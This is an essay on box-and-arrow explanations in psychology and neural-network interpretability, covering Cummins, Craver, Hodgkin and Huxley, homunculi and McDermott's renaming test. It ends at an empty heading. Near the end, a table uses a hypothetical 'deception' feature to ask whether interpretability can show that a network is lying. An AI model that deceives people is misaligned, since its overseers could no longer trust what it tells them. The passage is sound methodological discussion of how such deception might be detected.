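# Box-and-arrow models of minds and neural networks: what they explain and what they leave open

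## Explaining an ability by dividing it into simpler ones

A box-and-arrow diagram explains how a person, an animal or a machine does something by dividing the task into simpler operations. Each labelled box stands for one operation, and the arrows show the order of the operations or how they influence one another. Psychologists have drawn such diagrams of attention, memory and reasoning since the 1950s, and researchers now draw them of the artificial neural networks they train. Dividing a baffling ability into a few simpler operations can make it understandable. But a diagram can predict a system's behaviour exactly and still be wrong about how the system produces it, and philosophers disagree over how much a diagram explains if nobody has matched its boxes to working parts of the system.

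Box-and-arrow diagrams rely on functional analysis, which explains an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities that amount to it when exercised in an organised way. The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the standard statement of this method in *Functional Analysis* (1975), which starts from dispositions, the tendencies of things to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, and glass tends to shatter when struck. One way to explain a disposition is to show that it falls under a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water because they have less mass for their volume than water has, so by Archimedes' principle the water pushes them up with a force greater than their weight. The same laws of force and motion govern objects that sink.

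No comparable law covers baking a cake or multiplying two numbers. Cummins describes an analytical strategy for explaining abilities like these. It divides a disposition *d* of a thing *a* into other dispositions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, which belong to *a* or to its components, such that "programmed manifestation" of the smaller dispositions results in, or amounts to, a manifestation of *d*. "Programmed" here means organised in a way that could be written out as a program or a flow chart, whether or not a computer is involved. Each box in the chart calls for the exercise of one of the smaller dispositions, and anything that follows the chart to the end thereby does *d*. The flow chart is therefore part of the definition.

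Cummins tightened the definition in a 1983 book. As quoted in Weiskopf (2011), *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, it requires the smaller dispositions to be "less problematic" than the one they explain. Otherwise someone could divide the ability to add into an ability to read numerals and an ability to work out their sum, and be no closer to explaining addition. The 1975 paper had already offered a rough measure of an analysis's value. An analysis is more interesting when the smaller abilities are much less sophisticated than the large one and different in kind from it, and when the organisation that joins them is complex. Cummins gives a deliberately weak example, in which the noise of the circulatory system is analysed into the sounds of its parts. The analysis is true, but the parts do the same sort of thing as the whole, and their organisation explains almost nothing.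 The example at the other extreme is a machine that solves problems in logic, though its components can only store ones and zeros. Cummins concedes that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of case.

Psychologists have their own reason to explain abilities this way. Cummins pointed out in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000) that most laws in psychology are what psychologists call effects. In the McGurk effect, for example, a listener hears a consonant like the one the speaker's mouth appears to form. Citing the effect does not explain why a particular listener heard that consonant, because the effect is the regularity that needs explaining. Psychologists mostly study effects to understand abilities, such as seeing depth or learning a language.

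Diagrams of this kind were in use before the definition was written. The encyclopedia entry *Broadbent, Donald Eric* credits the British psychologist with what may have been the first flow chart of a cognitive model. In *Perception and Communication*, Broadbent (1958) proposed that the nervous system acts to some extent as a single channel of limited capacity. A filter selects what enters the channel by features such as the pitch, intensity or location of a sound, and a temporary store can hold other material for a few seconds until the channel can take it. Ten years later, in *Human Memory*, Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968) divided memory into three stores: a sensory register, which keeps a visual image for several hundred milliseconds; a short-term store, which loses its contents within about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them; and a fairly permanent long-term store. Early researchers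 in artificial intelligence used the same approach to write computer programs. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that a program of elementary information processes explains a piece of behaviour if it generates that behaviour, whatever hardware it runs on. Their own program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. They took this as strong evidence that people solve such problems in a similar way, since nobody had specified a serious rival explanation. They knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes.

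### Two diagrams for one sum

A small piece of arithmetic is enough to show the force of that objection. Take the ability to add two two-digit numbers, and the sum 36 + 59. Most people learn column addition at school:

```
ones: 6, 9 --> [ add the ones: 15 ] ------ 5 ------> [ join: 95 ]
                         |                                 ^
                      carry 1                              |
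                         v                                 |
tens: 3, 5 --> [ add the tens and the carry: 9 ] --- 9 ----+
```

The ones add up to 15, so 5 goes in the ones place and 1 carries to the tens. The tens add up to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95.

A different diagram has two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit:

```
36, 59 --> [ estimate: 36 + 60 = 96 ] --- 91 to 100 ---+


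|


+--> [ match: 95 ]


|
6, 9 ----> [ last digit of 6 + 9: 5 ] --- ends in 5 ---+
```

The upper route rounds 59 to the nearest ten and adds, which gives 96. Rounding to the nearest ten, with fives going up, makes a number at most 5 too large or 4 too small, so the true sum is somewhere from 91 to 100. The lower route uses only the final digits. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the sum must end in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once, and the only number from 91 to 100 that ends in 5 is 95. The same reasoning holds for every pair of two-digit numbers, so the method is as reliable as column addition.

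Both diagrams analyse the whole ability, and both satisfy Cummins's definition. Both include a box that adds 6 and 9, but they differ in how they handle the ten inside 15. Column addition carries it, so the adder must add the ones before the tens. The two-route method uses an estimate instead of a carry, and the estimate already allows for that ten. Its two routes can run at the same time and need only meet at the end. An observer who saw only questions and correct answers could not tell which method an adder was using. Mistakes might help a little. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, while a bad estimate can put the answer ten out in either direction. Researchers have since drawn a diagram of much the same shape for a language model, though the two-route method may look contrived.

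Cummins illustrates this with two machines that both multiply correctly. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The repeated adder takes twice as long to compute 24 times a number as 12 times the same number, while the time the partial-products machine takes depends on how many digits the multiplier has. These timings are by-products of how each machine exercises the ability to multiply, not part of the ability itself.

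### What an arrow can mean

The arrow for the carry in column addition can be read in two ways. On a logical reading, it means that the tens digit of the answer depends on whether the ones reach ten. This is true of the method, whether a child with a pencil or a pocket calculator carries it out. On a causal reading, it means that the part of the adder that registers the carry acts on the part that adds the tens. If someone blocked that influence, an answer that needed the carry would come out ten too low. In a mechanical adding machine, the ones wheel exerts this influence by pushing the tens wheel round a notch as it turns past 9.

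Knowing which steps of a task logically depend on others does not tell us how a machine that performs the task is causally arranged. When two numbers are added, the higher digits of the answer depend on the carry from the lower digits, but some electronic adders work out the higher digits before the carry arrives. They do this twice, once assuming a carry and once assuming none, and then use the carry to select the right version.

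Researchers differ in how much they claim with these diagrams. In the kind of flow chart Cummins had in mind, the arrows need only give the order of the steps. Atkinson and Shiffrin use arrows to show the transfer of information, by which they mean copying, so an item transferred from the short-term to the long-term store also remains in the short-term store. They drew a dashed line from the sensory register straight to long-term memory because they did not know whether any such transfer takes place. Broadbent went further and accepted that talk of information flow depends on causal relations. On this view, a filter might take various physiological forms, but anyone who could observe the nervous system directly could decide fairly easily whether a given structure was a filter.

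Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, set the strictest standard for arrows. Each arrow must stand for an activity that brings about the next stage, such as binding, diffusing or pushing. If nobody can specify the activity, the arrow is missing and the explanation has a gap. By that standard, the column diagram leaves nearly everything unexplained, because "carry 1" could describe a turning wheel, a pencil mark or a pulse of current.

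### Dividing an ability and dividing a system

This strictness follows from Machamer and colleagues' view that an explanation should describe a mechanism. They define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In their example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the far side and so change the voltage of the receiving cell. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors. The activities are the releasing, diffusing and binding, and the organisation includes how close together the two cells must lie. All of their cases come from neurobiology and molecular biology, and they left open whether the account extends to cognition.

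Other philosophers have since varied the wording. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) speak of parts and operations, as when the heart's chambers contract and its valves stop blood from running backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a widely adopted minimal definition that no longer requires regularity, so a mechanism may work only once. In all these versions, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon.

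Describing a mechanism involves dividing a system into parts, whereas functional analysis divides an ability into simpler abilities, which need not correspond to the system's parts. Sometimes they do correspond, as in a factory that can make a car because each station on the line can do one task and the stations do their tasks in the right order. In an electronic circuit diagram, each symbol stands for any component with a certain capacity, and the lines show how the components connect. Cummins observes that such a match is common in artefacts because it makes faults easier to diagnose and repair.

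By contrast, a cook's ability to bake a cake from a recipe divides into abilities that belong to the whole cook, such as measuring and stirring. Cummins gives a clearer example from arithmetic. A person who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper must multiply 2 by 7 and also add 5 and 1, the tens digits of the partial products 54 and 810. One could test for each of these sub-abilities separately, but as far as anyone knows, no component of the person has the function of adding 5 and 1. Weiskopf takes a perceptual example from Cummins's 1983 book. If someone sees an afterimage against a wall and walks towards the wall, the image seems to shrink. The analysis explains this by the perceiver's abilities to tell whether an object is present, to register the size of the image on the retina and the distance to the wall, and to compute an apparent size from the two. It does not name any part of the brain.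 Weiskopf presents functional analysis in general as dividing an ability into sub-abilities of the whole system, whereas Cummins's broader 1975 definition also allowed sub-abilities to belong to components.

Dividing an ability into simpler ones is easily confused with dividing a system into parts. The article on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how researchers might divide memory for past episodes into encoding, storage and retrieval, and then further by the kind of information, such as the order of events or their location. It counts each such division as a division of a whole into parts. That may turn out to be right for memory, but the analysis alone does not show that a separate part carries out each simpler ability.

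Still, Cummins thinks the two divisions are related, because an analysis has to end in abilities that can be explained by taking the system itself apart. Until it does, there is no reason to think it explains the ability as it exists in that particular system. Mechanists, the philosophers who hold that explaining how such a system works means describing its mechanism, go further and call the analysis incomplete unless it describes the parts.

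### Trained neural networks

The distinction matters just as much for artificial neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and outputs a number. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are called activations. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Today's language models also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, so that the processing of a word can draw on words much earlier in the sentence. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, so no programmer writes out the steps the network follows. To find out what happens inside a trained network, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that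 they treat as standing for something, such as a number's ending in 5. They also look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that they believe produce one behaviour, and they use ablation, which means removing or blanking a part of the network to see what changes.

Cummins noted in 2000 that people can train a network to do a task they have no idea how to do themselves, and may understand little better afterwards how the network does it. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and follow every influence of one unit on another, which no psychologist can do with a brain. To explain the ability, they would still need to work out which of the network's many multiplications and additions together amount to simpler abilities, such as rounding a number or carrying a one.

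## Possible, plausible and actual mechanisms

A diagram of how a machine adds may be wrong, or it may be right but leave out most of how the machine works. The philosopher Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms*, proposed a separate scale for each of these failings in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) and used both again in a book a year later.

Models of mechanisms can be placed on a scale from how-possibly through how-plausibly to how-actually. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon, and its author may have no idea whether those parts exist. Whether such a conjecture explains anything is disputed. A how-plausibly model fits what researchers already know about the system, to a greater or lesser degree. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce the phenomenon.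 Craver uses a slide rule as an example of a model that works but is wrong. It has two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, and sliding one along the other adds two logarithms, which multiplies the numbers. The slide rule reproduces the human ability to multiply, but most people do not multiply that way.

The other scale measures completeness. It starts with the mechanism sketch, which has gaps. Some authors mark the gaps with question marks or empty boxes, and others hide them with filler terms such as "encode", which stand for an activity without describing it. Mechanism schemas, which leave out detail on purpose, are further along. An ideally complete description, at the far end, would include every relevant part, activity and feature of the organisation. Craver does not recommend aiming for one, because it would be too unwieldy for making predictions and nobody could keep track of it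 all.

Phenomenal models lie at the other extreme, beyond even the barest sketch. They reproduce behaviour, sometimes accurately, but unlike how-possibly models they include no proposed mechanism. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky, but nobody now thinks that the circles move them. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, in ångströms, as 3645.6 × *n*²/(*n*² − 4). Setting *n* = 3 gives about 6,562, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, but the formula does not explain why hydrogen glows red.

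A description's place on one scale does not fix its place on the other. Take the mechanical adding machine, which carries by means of wheels:

| | Right about this machine | Wrong about this machine |
|---|---|---|
| Little detail | "The ones wheel moves the tens wheel on after 9" | "The machine estimates the sum, then matches its last digit" |
| Much detail | A drawing of every wheel, tooth and spring | A full wiring diagram of an electronic adder that gives the same answers |

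Adding detail to a description moves it down the table but not from right to left. The wiring diagram might list hundreds of components, none of which the machine contains. Most box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind belong in the top row, but their lack of detail doesn't show which column they belong in.

The distinction is less clear in Craver's definitions than in the table. Weiskopf points out that the word "sketch" covers both harmless and harmful omissions. For example, an anatomist can describe the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, as three connected regions or, in much more detail, as an arrangement of cell types, layers and connections. The three-region description is coarse but correct. If it left out a region that contributes to how the hippocampus works, it would be misleading, and calling it merely incomplete would hide the mistake.

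### Truth or evidence

Craver and Weiskopf also disagree about what moves a model towards the how-actually end. Craver requires the model's components to correspond to components of the real mechanism. If the boxes and arrows of a diagram match no real parts and activities, Craver counts the diagram as a redescription of the phenomenon or a how-possibly model, even if it gives the right output for every input.

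On Weiskopf's reading, the scale measures how much evidence supports the model. Researchers usually start with several conjectures, discard those that fit badly and eventually treat the best-supported one as the actual mechanism. A conjecture might be accurate from the start, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from a settled account. Some mechanists agree, including Povich, who observes in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* that a how-possibly model becomes a how-actually model through testing, without any change to the model itself, whereas a sketch becomes a schema when its missing parts are filled in.

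A lucky guess shows how these readings differ. Suppose the adding machine sits in a sealed case, and a visitor who has never seen one correctly guesses that a ones wheel inside pushes a tens wheel. If a how-actually model only has to correspond to the real mechanism, the visitor already has one, though nobody, including the visitor, has any reason to think so. If the distinction depends on evidence, the visitor has a how-possibly model until somebody opens the case, and it then becomes a how-actually model without any change to its content.

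The evidential reading seems closer to how scientists treat one another's proposals, but it gives an odd result when the evidence supports a false model. Suppose every available test favours the wheel model, but the machine actually contains an electronic adder that makes a clicking noise. The wheel model would then count as the how-actually model, even though the machine has no wheels. Weiskopf admits that the terminology is uncomfortable here.

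Craver's wording invites confusion because "loosely constrained conjecture" describes the state of the evidence, while "real components" describes a match with the world. It is clearer to ask separately whether a diagram's boxes match working parts and how good the reasons are for thinking so. A diagram whose boxes don't match cannot show how the system works, even if the evidence once supported it. A diagram that matches by luck does show how the system works, but nobody yet has good reason to rely on it.

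### The nerve impulse in one equation

Craver's main example is a physiological model that predicted very accurately before anyone knew the mechanism. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, or action potential, the voltage quickly rises to about +35 millivolts and then falls below its resting value. Charged atoms of sodium and potassium, called ions, carry the current by crossing the cell's membrane.

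Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction and excitation in nerve*, worked with the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick. They used a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter records the current. When they replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, which cannot get through the membrane, the inward current vanished and left the potassium current on its own. Subtracting that from the total gave the sodium current. They then wrote an equation for all the current crossing a patch of membrane:

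```
I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − VK) + gNa m³h (V − VNa) + gL (V − VL)
```

*I* is the total current and *V* is the membrane's voltage, measured from its resting value. The four terms after the equals sign stand for four currents that flow side by side:

- *C* d*V*/d*t* is the current that charges the membrane. Opposite charges collect on its two faces, as in a capacitor, and *C* measures how much charge it can store for a given voltage.
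- *g*K *n*⁴ (*V* − *V*K) is the potassium current. *g*K is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for potassium, meaning how easily potassium can cross when nothing holds it back, and *n*⁴ is the fraction of that conductance in force at the moment. *V*K is the voltage at which the electrical force on the ions exactly balances their tendency to spread to where they are scarcer, so the further *V* is from *V*K, the harder potassium flows.
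- *g*Na *m*³*h* (*V* − *V*Na) is the sodium current. It has the same form, with *m*³*h* as the fraction.
- *g*L (*V* − *V*L) is a small leak of chloride and other ions, with a constant conductance.

Most of the ingenuity went into the variables *n*, *m* and *h*, which each range between 0 and 1. The rule for *n* is d*n*/d*t* = α(1 − *n*) − β*n*, where α and β depend only on the voltage. The rules for *m* and *h* have the same form.

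Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to fit the shape of the measured curves. When the voltage inside rises, the potassium conductance increases slowly at first and then faster, but when the voltage returns to rest, the conductance starts to fall at once. A fourth power behaves like this. The curve 1 − e^(−*t*) rises steeply from the start, but its fourth power starts almost flat, while the fourth power of e^(−*t*) is e^(−4*t*), which drops immediately. The 4 did not come from counting four physical parts. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the potassium curves better, but decided the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

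Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical picture as an illustration. In it, sodium can cross the membrane at a given site only when three activating particles have moved to the inner side and no inactivating particle is blocking the way. *m* is the chance that a given activating particle is in position, and *h* is the chance that the site is unblocked. If the particles move independently, the chance that the site is open is *m* × *m* × *m* × *h*.

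In the 1952 formulas, *m* is about 0.05 and *h* about 0.6 at rest, so *m*³*h* is less than 0.0001 and almost no sodium enters. If a jump in voltage raises *m* to 0.9 before *h* has had time to change, *m*³*h* becomes 0.729 × 0.6, or about 0.44. Sodium rushes in and drives the voltage up further. The slower inactivating particles then move into place, so *h* falls and the sodium current dies away, while potassium flows out and brings the voltage down.

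The equations' constants came entirely from the voltage-clamp records and were not adjusted afterwards. With these constants, the equations predicted with fair accuracy the form and speed of the impulse and the period afterwards when the fibre is hard to fire again. They also reproduced a strange effect in which a fibre fires because a current that had been holding it below its resting voltage suddenly stops. The worst failure was that the calculated exchange of potassium per impulse was too large.

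Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless wrote that this success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the fibre's behaviour equally well. For sodium, they could have replaced *m* and *h* with one variable that followed a more complicated rule, but they chose two variables because these were easier to apply. Someone who had started from the one-variable equation might have imagined quite different particles, or no particles at all.

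Hodgkin and Huxley had also learned from an earlier conjecture how little a good fit can prove. They had supposed that a negatively charged, fat-soluble carrier moved sodium across the membrane. The calculated relation between sodium current and voltage agreed reasonably well with measurements taken a fraction of a millisecond after a change in voltage. But the carriers' own movement should have produced a large outward current before any sodium came in, and the recordings showed no sign of one. They gave up that version, but allowed that sodium might still cross with another kind of carrier.

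### How "channel" acquired a mechanism

In the 1960s the physiologists Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong set out to find what lets the ions through. Hille (1999) recalls that their first papers assumed that ions pass through water-filled pores, which they called channels. They took the channels to be proteins with gates that swing open and shut, and thought sodium and potassium had separate ones. Many colleagues thought this premature. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes a 1966 meeting of the Biophysical Society where Hille and Armstrong both had "channel" in the titles of their talks. The chairman began by banning the word from the session, and after they protested he allowed it "provided it did not imply any mechanism". As late as 1978, three of the five reviewers of a paper on potassium channels by Hille and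 a colleague called it "uncritical salesmanship".

Craver describes "channel" in those years as a filler term for a mechanism that someone would name later. The sceptics wanted people to use it that way, but Hille and Armstrong used it for a how-possibly model with several testable parts. They listed the model's assumptions, so experimenters knew what to look for.

A poison found in certain fish stopped the sodium current and left the potassium current alone, and another chemical did the reverse, which suggested that the two ions took separate routes. Hille found that some fairly large ions could pass through the sodium route while the smaller methylammonium ion could not, so the route was not selecting ions by size alone. Armstrong put a molecule with a charged head and a long oily tail inside a squid fibre. The potassium current started normally and then faded, as though the molecule had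 drifted into an open pore and plugged it. From the speed of this kind of blocking, Armstrong estimated that about one potassium ion crossed each conducting unit every microsecond, which seemed too fast for a carrier.

Another clue was a small current that Hodgkin and Huxley had predicted but failed to find. Charged particles moving within the membrane must produce it. They detected none, and estimated that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the sodium current. Researchers recorded it in 1973, at about 2 per cent of the sodium current's peak. This by-product apparently plays no part in the nerve's signalling, just as the time Cummins's multiplying machines take is no part of multiplying. But Craver argues that any how-actually model has to account for it, and many models that get the impulse right would not.

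Physiologists later recorded the current through single channels and found that it switched on and off in abrupt steps. Biochemists purified the sodium channel from electric eels and showed that it let sodium through when they put it into artificial membranes. Craver gives several tests for telling real parts from useful fictions. Two of them are that independent techniques should detect the part and that researchers should be able to use it to change other things in the system. By the 1980s channels passed these tests easily. The techniques have different weaknesses, so it is very unlikely that they would all point to something that did not exist.

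In 1984 a team worked out the sequence of the sodium channel protein from its gene. The protein has four similar sections, each with a positively charged stretch that moves outward when the inside of the cell becomes less negative. A loop between the third and fourth sections swings in and plugs the pore. Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined negative particles moving inward, which is electrically equivalent. Their single inactivating particle resembles the loop, but their three activating particles do not match the four charged stretches. The number does match for the potassium channel, which has four subunits with one charged stretch each. Hodgkin and Huxley had raised *n* to the fourth power for simplicity.

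Craver calls the resemblance imperfect and "merely fortuitous". The case is like the sealed adding machine, except that the guess was only partly right. Hodgkin and Huxley judged their picture by the evidence they had, and by that standard it was a how-possibly model in 1952, whatever the protein later turned out to look like. The evidence at the time supported the parts that matched no better than the parts that did not.

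### What the equations explained without the channels

One objection to Craver is that the equations explained something long before anyone had identified a channel protein, because physiologists could use them to work out how the impulse would change if the fibre were colder or if there were less sodium outside it. Craver largely accepts an influential view of causal explanation on which the mark of an explanation is that people can use it to answer what-if questions like these.

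Part of Craver's reply is that mathematical dependence is not causal dependence. One can rearrange an equation to solve for any variable. For example, the formula for a pendulum can be used to calculate the time of its swing from its length or the length from the time, but only the length is a cause. The modeler therefore has to specify which quantities affect which, in addition to giving the equation.

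Craver also compares the equations to Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it travels on. We can use the law to calculate how changing one angle would change the other, and so explain why a particular beam bent as much as it did, but the law doesn't explain why light bends at all when it enters glass. Similarly, the equations show how conductance depends on voltage but not why. Weiskopf agrees that they can be used to answer some what-if questions but not others, particularly those about interfering with the system's inner workings.

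Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, refine this reply by arguing that whether a law explains anything depends on the question. When a child heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the gas law that links temperature, pressure and volume helps explain what caused the pop. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols. In the same way, the squid equations can help explain why a fibre fired after a particular shock, but not why its permeability to sodium (how easily sodium crosses) changes with voltage.

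This seems right about permeability, but Craver overstates how modest Hodgkin and Huxley were. He reports them as insisting that their model is not explanatory, yet in the paragraph after the denial he quotes, they say they consider it established that simple permeability changes are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena their equations had fitted. They claimed to explain how permeability changes produce the impulse, though not how the membrane changes its permeability. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, likewise argues that Craver misreads them and that their model is both causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, holds that they deliberately left out molecular detail to explain the whole cell's behaviour as the product of many small events.

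The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Craver grants that Hodgkin and Huxley's background knowledge of ions and currents amounted to a partial explanation. He applies the label "phenomenal" most firmly to the equations for *n*, *m* and *h*. A diagram of the 1952 account would show real currents acting on a real voltage, with one black box for the permeability changes. The contents of that box matter when someone interferes with it. In the 1970s Armstrong and colleagues found that a protein-cutting enzyme inside the fibre stops the sodium current from shutting off. Anyone could have calculated the resulting current in 1952 by fixing *h* at 1, but the equations gave no reason to expect that an enzyme would have this effect.

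## Labels that stand in for an unknown process

Hodgkin and Huxley admitted in print that they could not explain how the membrane changes its permeability. Such a gap is harder to notice when a label stands in for the missing explanation. In a diagram of memory, a box labelled "encode the word" looks as informative as a box labelled "add the ones" in a diagram of addition. But most people can spell out how to add 6 and 9, whereas nobody can yet spell out everything a brain does when it encodes a word. The label names the result, which is that the person can remember the word later, but it is easily mistaken for an explanation of how the brain produces that result.

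Craver gives "activate", "inhibit", "produce" and "represent" as further examples of filler terms, but does not object to every use of them. A filler term does no harm if it is an acknowledged placeholder for future work, or if its users could replace it with something their science already understands. For example, a biologist who writes that a gene "codes for" a protein can explain that the cell copies the gene into RNA and then joins amino acids in the order the RNA specifies. Filler terms cause trouble when people use them for a process they do not understand and then forget that the terms were provisional. Craver calls the result an illusion of understanding, and says that neuroscientists often disparage people who build such models as "boxologists".

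On this account, whether a label is harmless depends on what its users could put in its place, which the diagram alone doesn't show. When Hille and Armstrong used "channel", it stood for a testable conjecture about pores, while many of their colleagues would accept it only as a name for something unknown. Harmlessness is also a low standard, because an acknowledged placeholder misleads fewer people than a forgotten one but explains no more. "Codes for" does better because it abbreviates an explanation that somebody already has.

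### A mind inside the box

Some labels create a worse problem because they name an ability as hard to explain as the one the diagram is about. Suppose a diagram of how people translate Russian into English has two boxes, "understand the Russian sentence" and "say the same thing in English". Whatever occupies the first box has to understand Russian, which is most of what needed explaining. Philosophers call such an occupant a homunculus, Latin for "little man". If the homunculus understands sentences the way a person does, it needs a homunculus of its own, and so on without end.

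The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered this objection in a 1968 paper. He imagined a little man in the head who ties shoes by fetching a book of instructions and following them, and argued that this becomes a real explanation once someone breaks the instructions down into operations so elementary that carrying them out takes no further instructions. In the 1970s Daniel Dennett made the same point about teams of these little men, or homunculi. He argued that a team is progress as long as each member is less intelligent than the whole, and that their jobs can be divided until the last homunculi only have to answer yes or no, which a machine can do. William Lycan added that the division runs through many levels, with no sharp line between the homunculi and the machinery beneath them. Craver accepts this picture as a helpful first description of how sciences such as physiology and cognitive neuroscience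 explain things.

Looking up a word in a printed dictionary is a good example of the reply. A person can open the dictionary in the middle, compare the word with the entry there, discard the half that cannot contain it, and repeat with the other half. In a dictionary of 60,000 entries, this takes at most 16 comparisons. Comparing two words means comparing their letters from left to right until two differ, and comparing two letters means checking which comes earlier in the alphabet. A simple electronic circuit can do that if it stores each letter as a number, so no step requires understanding a word. People may not use dictionaries this way, and the analysis shows only that the ability does not require a little reader in the head.

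The reply works here because each step requires less intelligence than the one above it, and the last requires none. The recipe also determines which step comes next. Without that, a diagram could consist entirely of simple boxes and still need a homunculus to decide which box should act and when. The translation diagram fails more obviously because nearly all the difficulty stays in one box. Dividing "understand" into "find the meaning of each word" and "work out what the speaker intends" would not help much unless someone could also show how to do the second using simpler steps.

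### The central executive

The central executive, psychology's best-known supervisor of this kind, comes from Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, the system that holds and works on information for a few seconds, as when someone does a sum in their head. The executive directs attention and coordinates two stores, one for speech sounds and one for visual and spatial material. Psychologists soon learned a good deal about the stores, but they attributed to the executive whatever the stores could not do, such as planning, choosing strategies and switching between tasks.

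Baddeley described the early central executive as a ragbag, and later accepted that it was a homunculus. He thought homunculi could be useful if researchers treated them as markers of what still needed explaining rather than as explanations. Researchers could then identify the homunculus's jobs and explain them one at a time, until they no longer needed it. By Craver's standard, the central executive was a harmless placeholder, at least as Baddeley used it.

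Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, examined three of those jobs. Shifting is switching between tasks, updating is monitoring the contents of working memory and replacing what is out of date, and inhibition is holding back a habitual response. They gave 137 college students nine fairly simple tasks, three for each job. In the inhibition tasks, the students had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, look away from a sudden flash, and stop themselves from pressing a key when they heard a tone.

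No task measures inhibition alone. Naming an ink colour also takes colour vision and speech, so a student might do badly for reasons unrelated to holding back a response. Miyake and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that estimates what the three tasks for each job have in common and sets aside what is specific to each task. If one all-purpose executive did everything, a student who was good at shifting should be equally good at updating and inhibition, so the correlations between the three estimates should be close to 1, whereas unrelated jobs should give correlations close to 0. The actual correlations were between 0.42 and 0.63.

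The students also took more complex tests that psychologists often use to measure executive ability. Performance on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning, depended mostly on shifting. Performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, depended mostly on inhibition. Performance on two tasks at once was not related to any of the three jobs, although coordinating two activities was supposed to be one of the central executive's functions.

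Later work has kept the general idea but not the exact set of boxes. Friedman and Miyake (2016), in *Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, still describe executive functions as partly shared and partly distinct. But Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, reviewed analyses of 46 samples with 9,756 participants and found that the number of separate functions varied with age. For preschool children, researchers most often settled on one or two functions. Some analyses fitted a general ability plus separate abilities for shifting and updating, but no separate ability for inhibition.

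Dividing the executive into separate abilities was still an improvement, because researchers can measure "shifting" with specific tasks and test predictions about it. But correlations between people's scores show only that the abilities vary partly independently, not how anyone exercises them. "Inhibit" is itself on Craver's list of filler terms, and something in the brain still has to determine which responses to hold back. The homunculus has fewer functions than it had in 1974, but these correlations don't show that the remaining ones are simple enough for a machine to carry out.

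### McDermott's renaming test

The name a programmer gives a piece of code does not affect how it runs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers were naming parts of their programs after the abilities they wanted the parts to have. In a passage reprinted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". He said the researcher should call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it does some part of understanding.

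This test suits trained networks because their parts come without names. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for the thing in the input that the pattern supposedly stands for. Renaming a feature removes what the pattern stands for, which philosophers call the content, and leaves the pattern itself, which they call the vehicle.

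Suppose researchers find a feature that is active in many passages where a character tells a lie, and label it "deception". If they rename it "feature 34", some of their predictions survive and others lose their support:

| Prediction | Does it survive the renaming? |
|---|---|
| The feature will be active in more passages like the ones already examined | Yes, because the record of its activity supports this |
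| Blanking it will change the output as it did in earlier tests | Yes, if someone has run those tests |
| It will strengthen a particular feature in a later layer | Yes, if someone has measured that influence |
| It will be active when the network itself gives a false answer | No, because reading about a lie is different from telling one |
| Blanking it will make the network honest | No |
| If it is inactive, the network is not deceiving anyone | No |

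The last three predictions depend on the English word "deception", which covers telling lies, hearing them and reading about them. All three could be true, and researchers can test them. A prediction that passes will hold just as well if the feature is called "feature 34". Labels used this way are a helpful source of hypotheses, and nobody could keep track of thousands of numbered features without them. McDermott's objection applies when the label is the only reason to believe the prediction.

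### Labels written by machines

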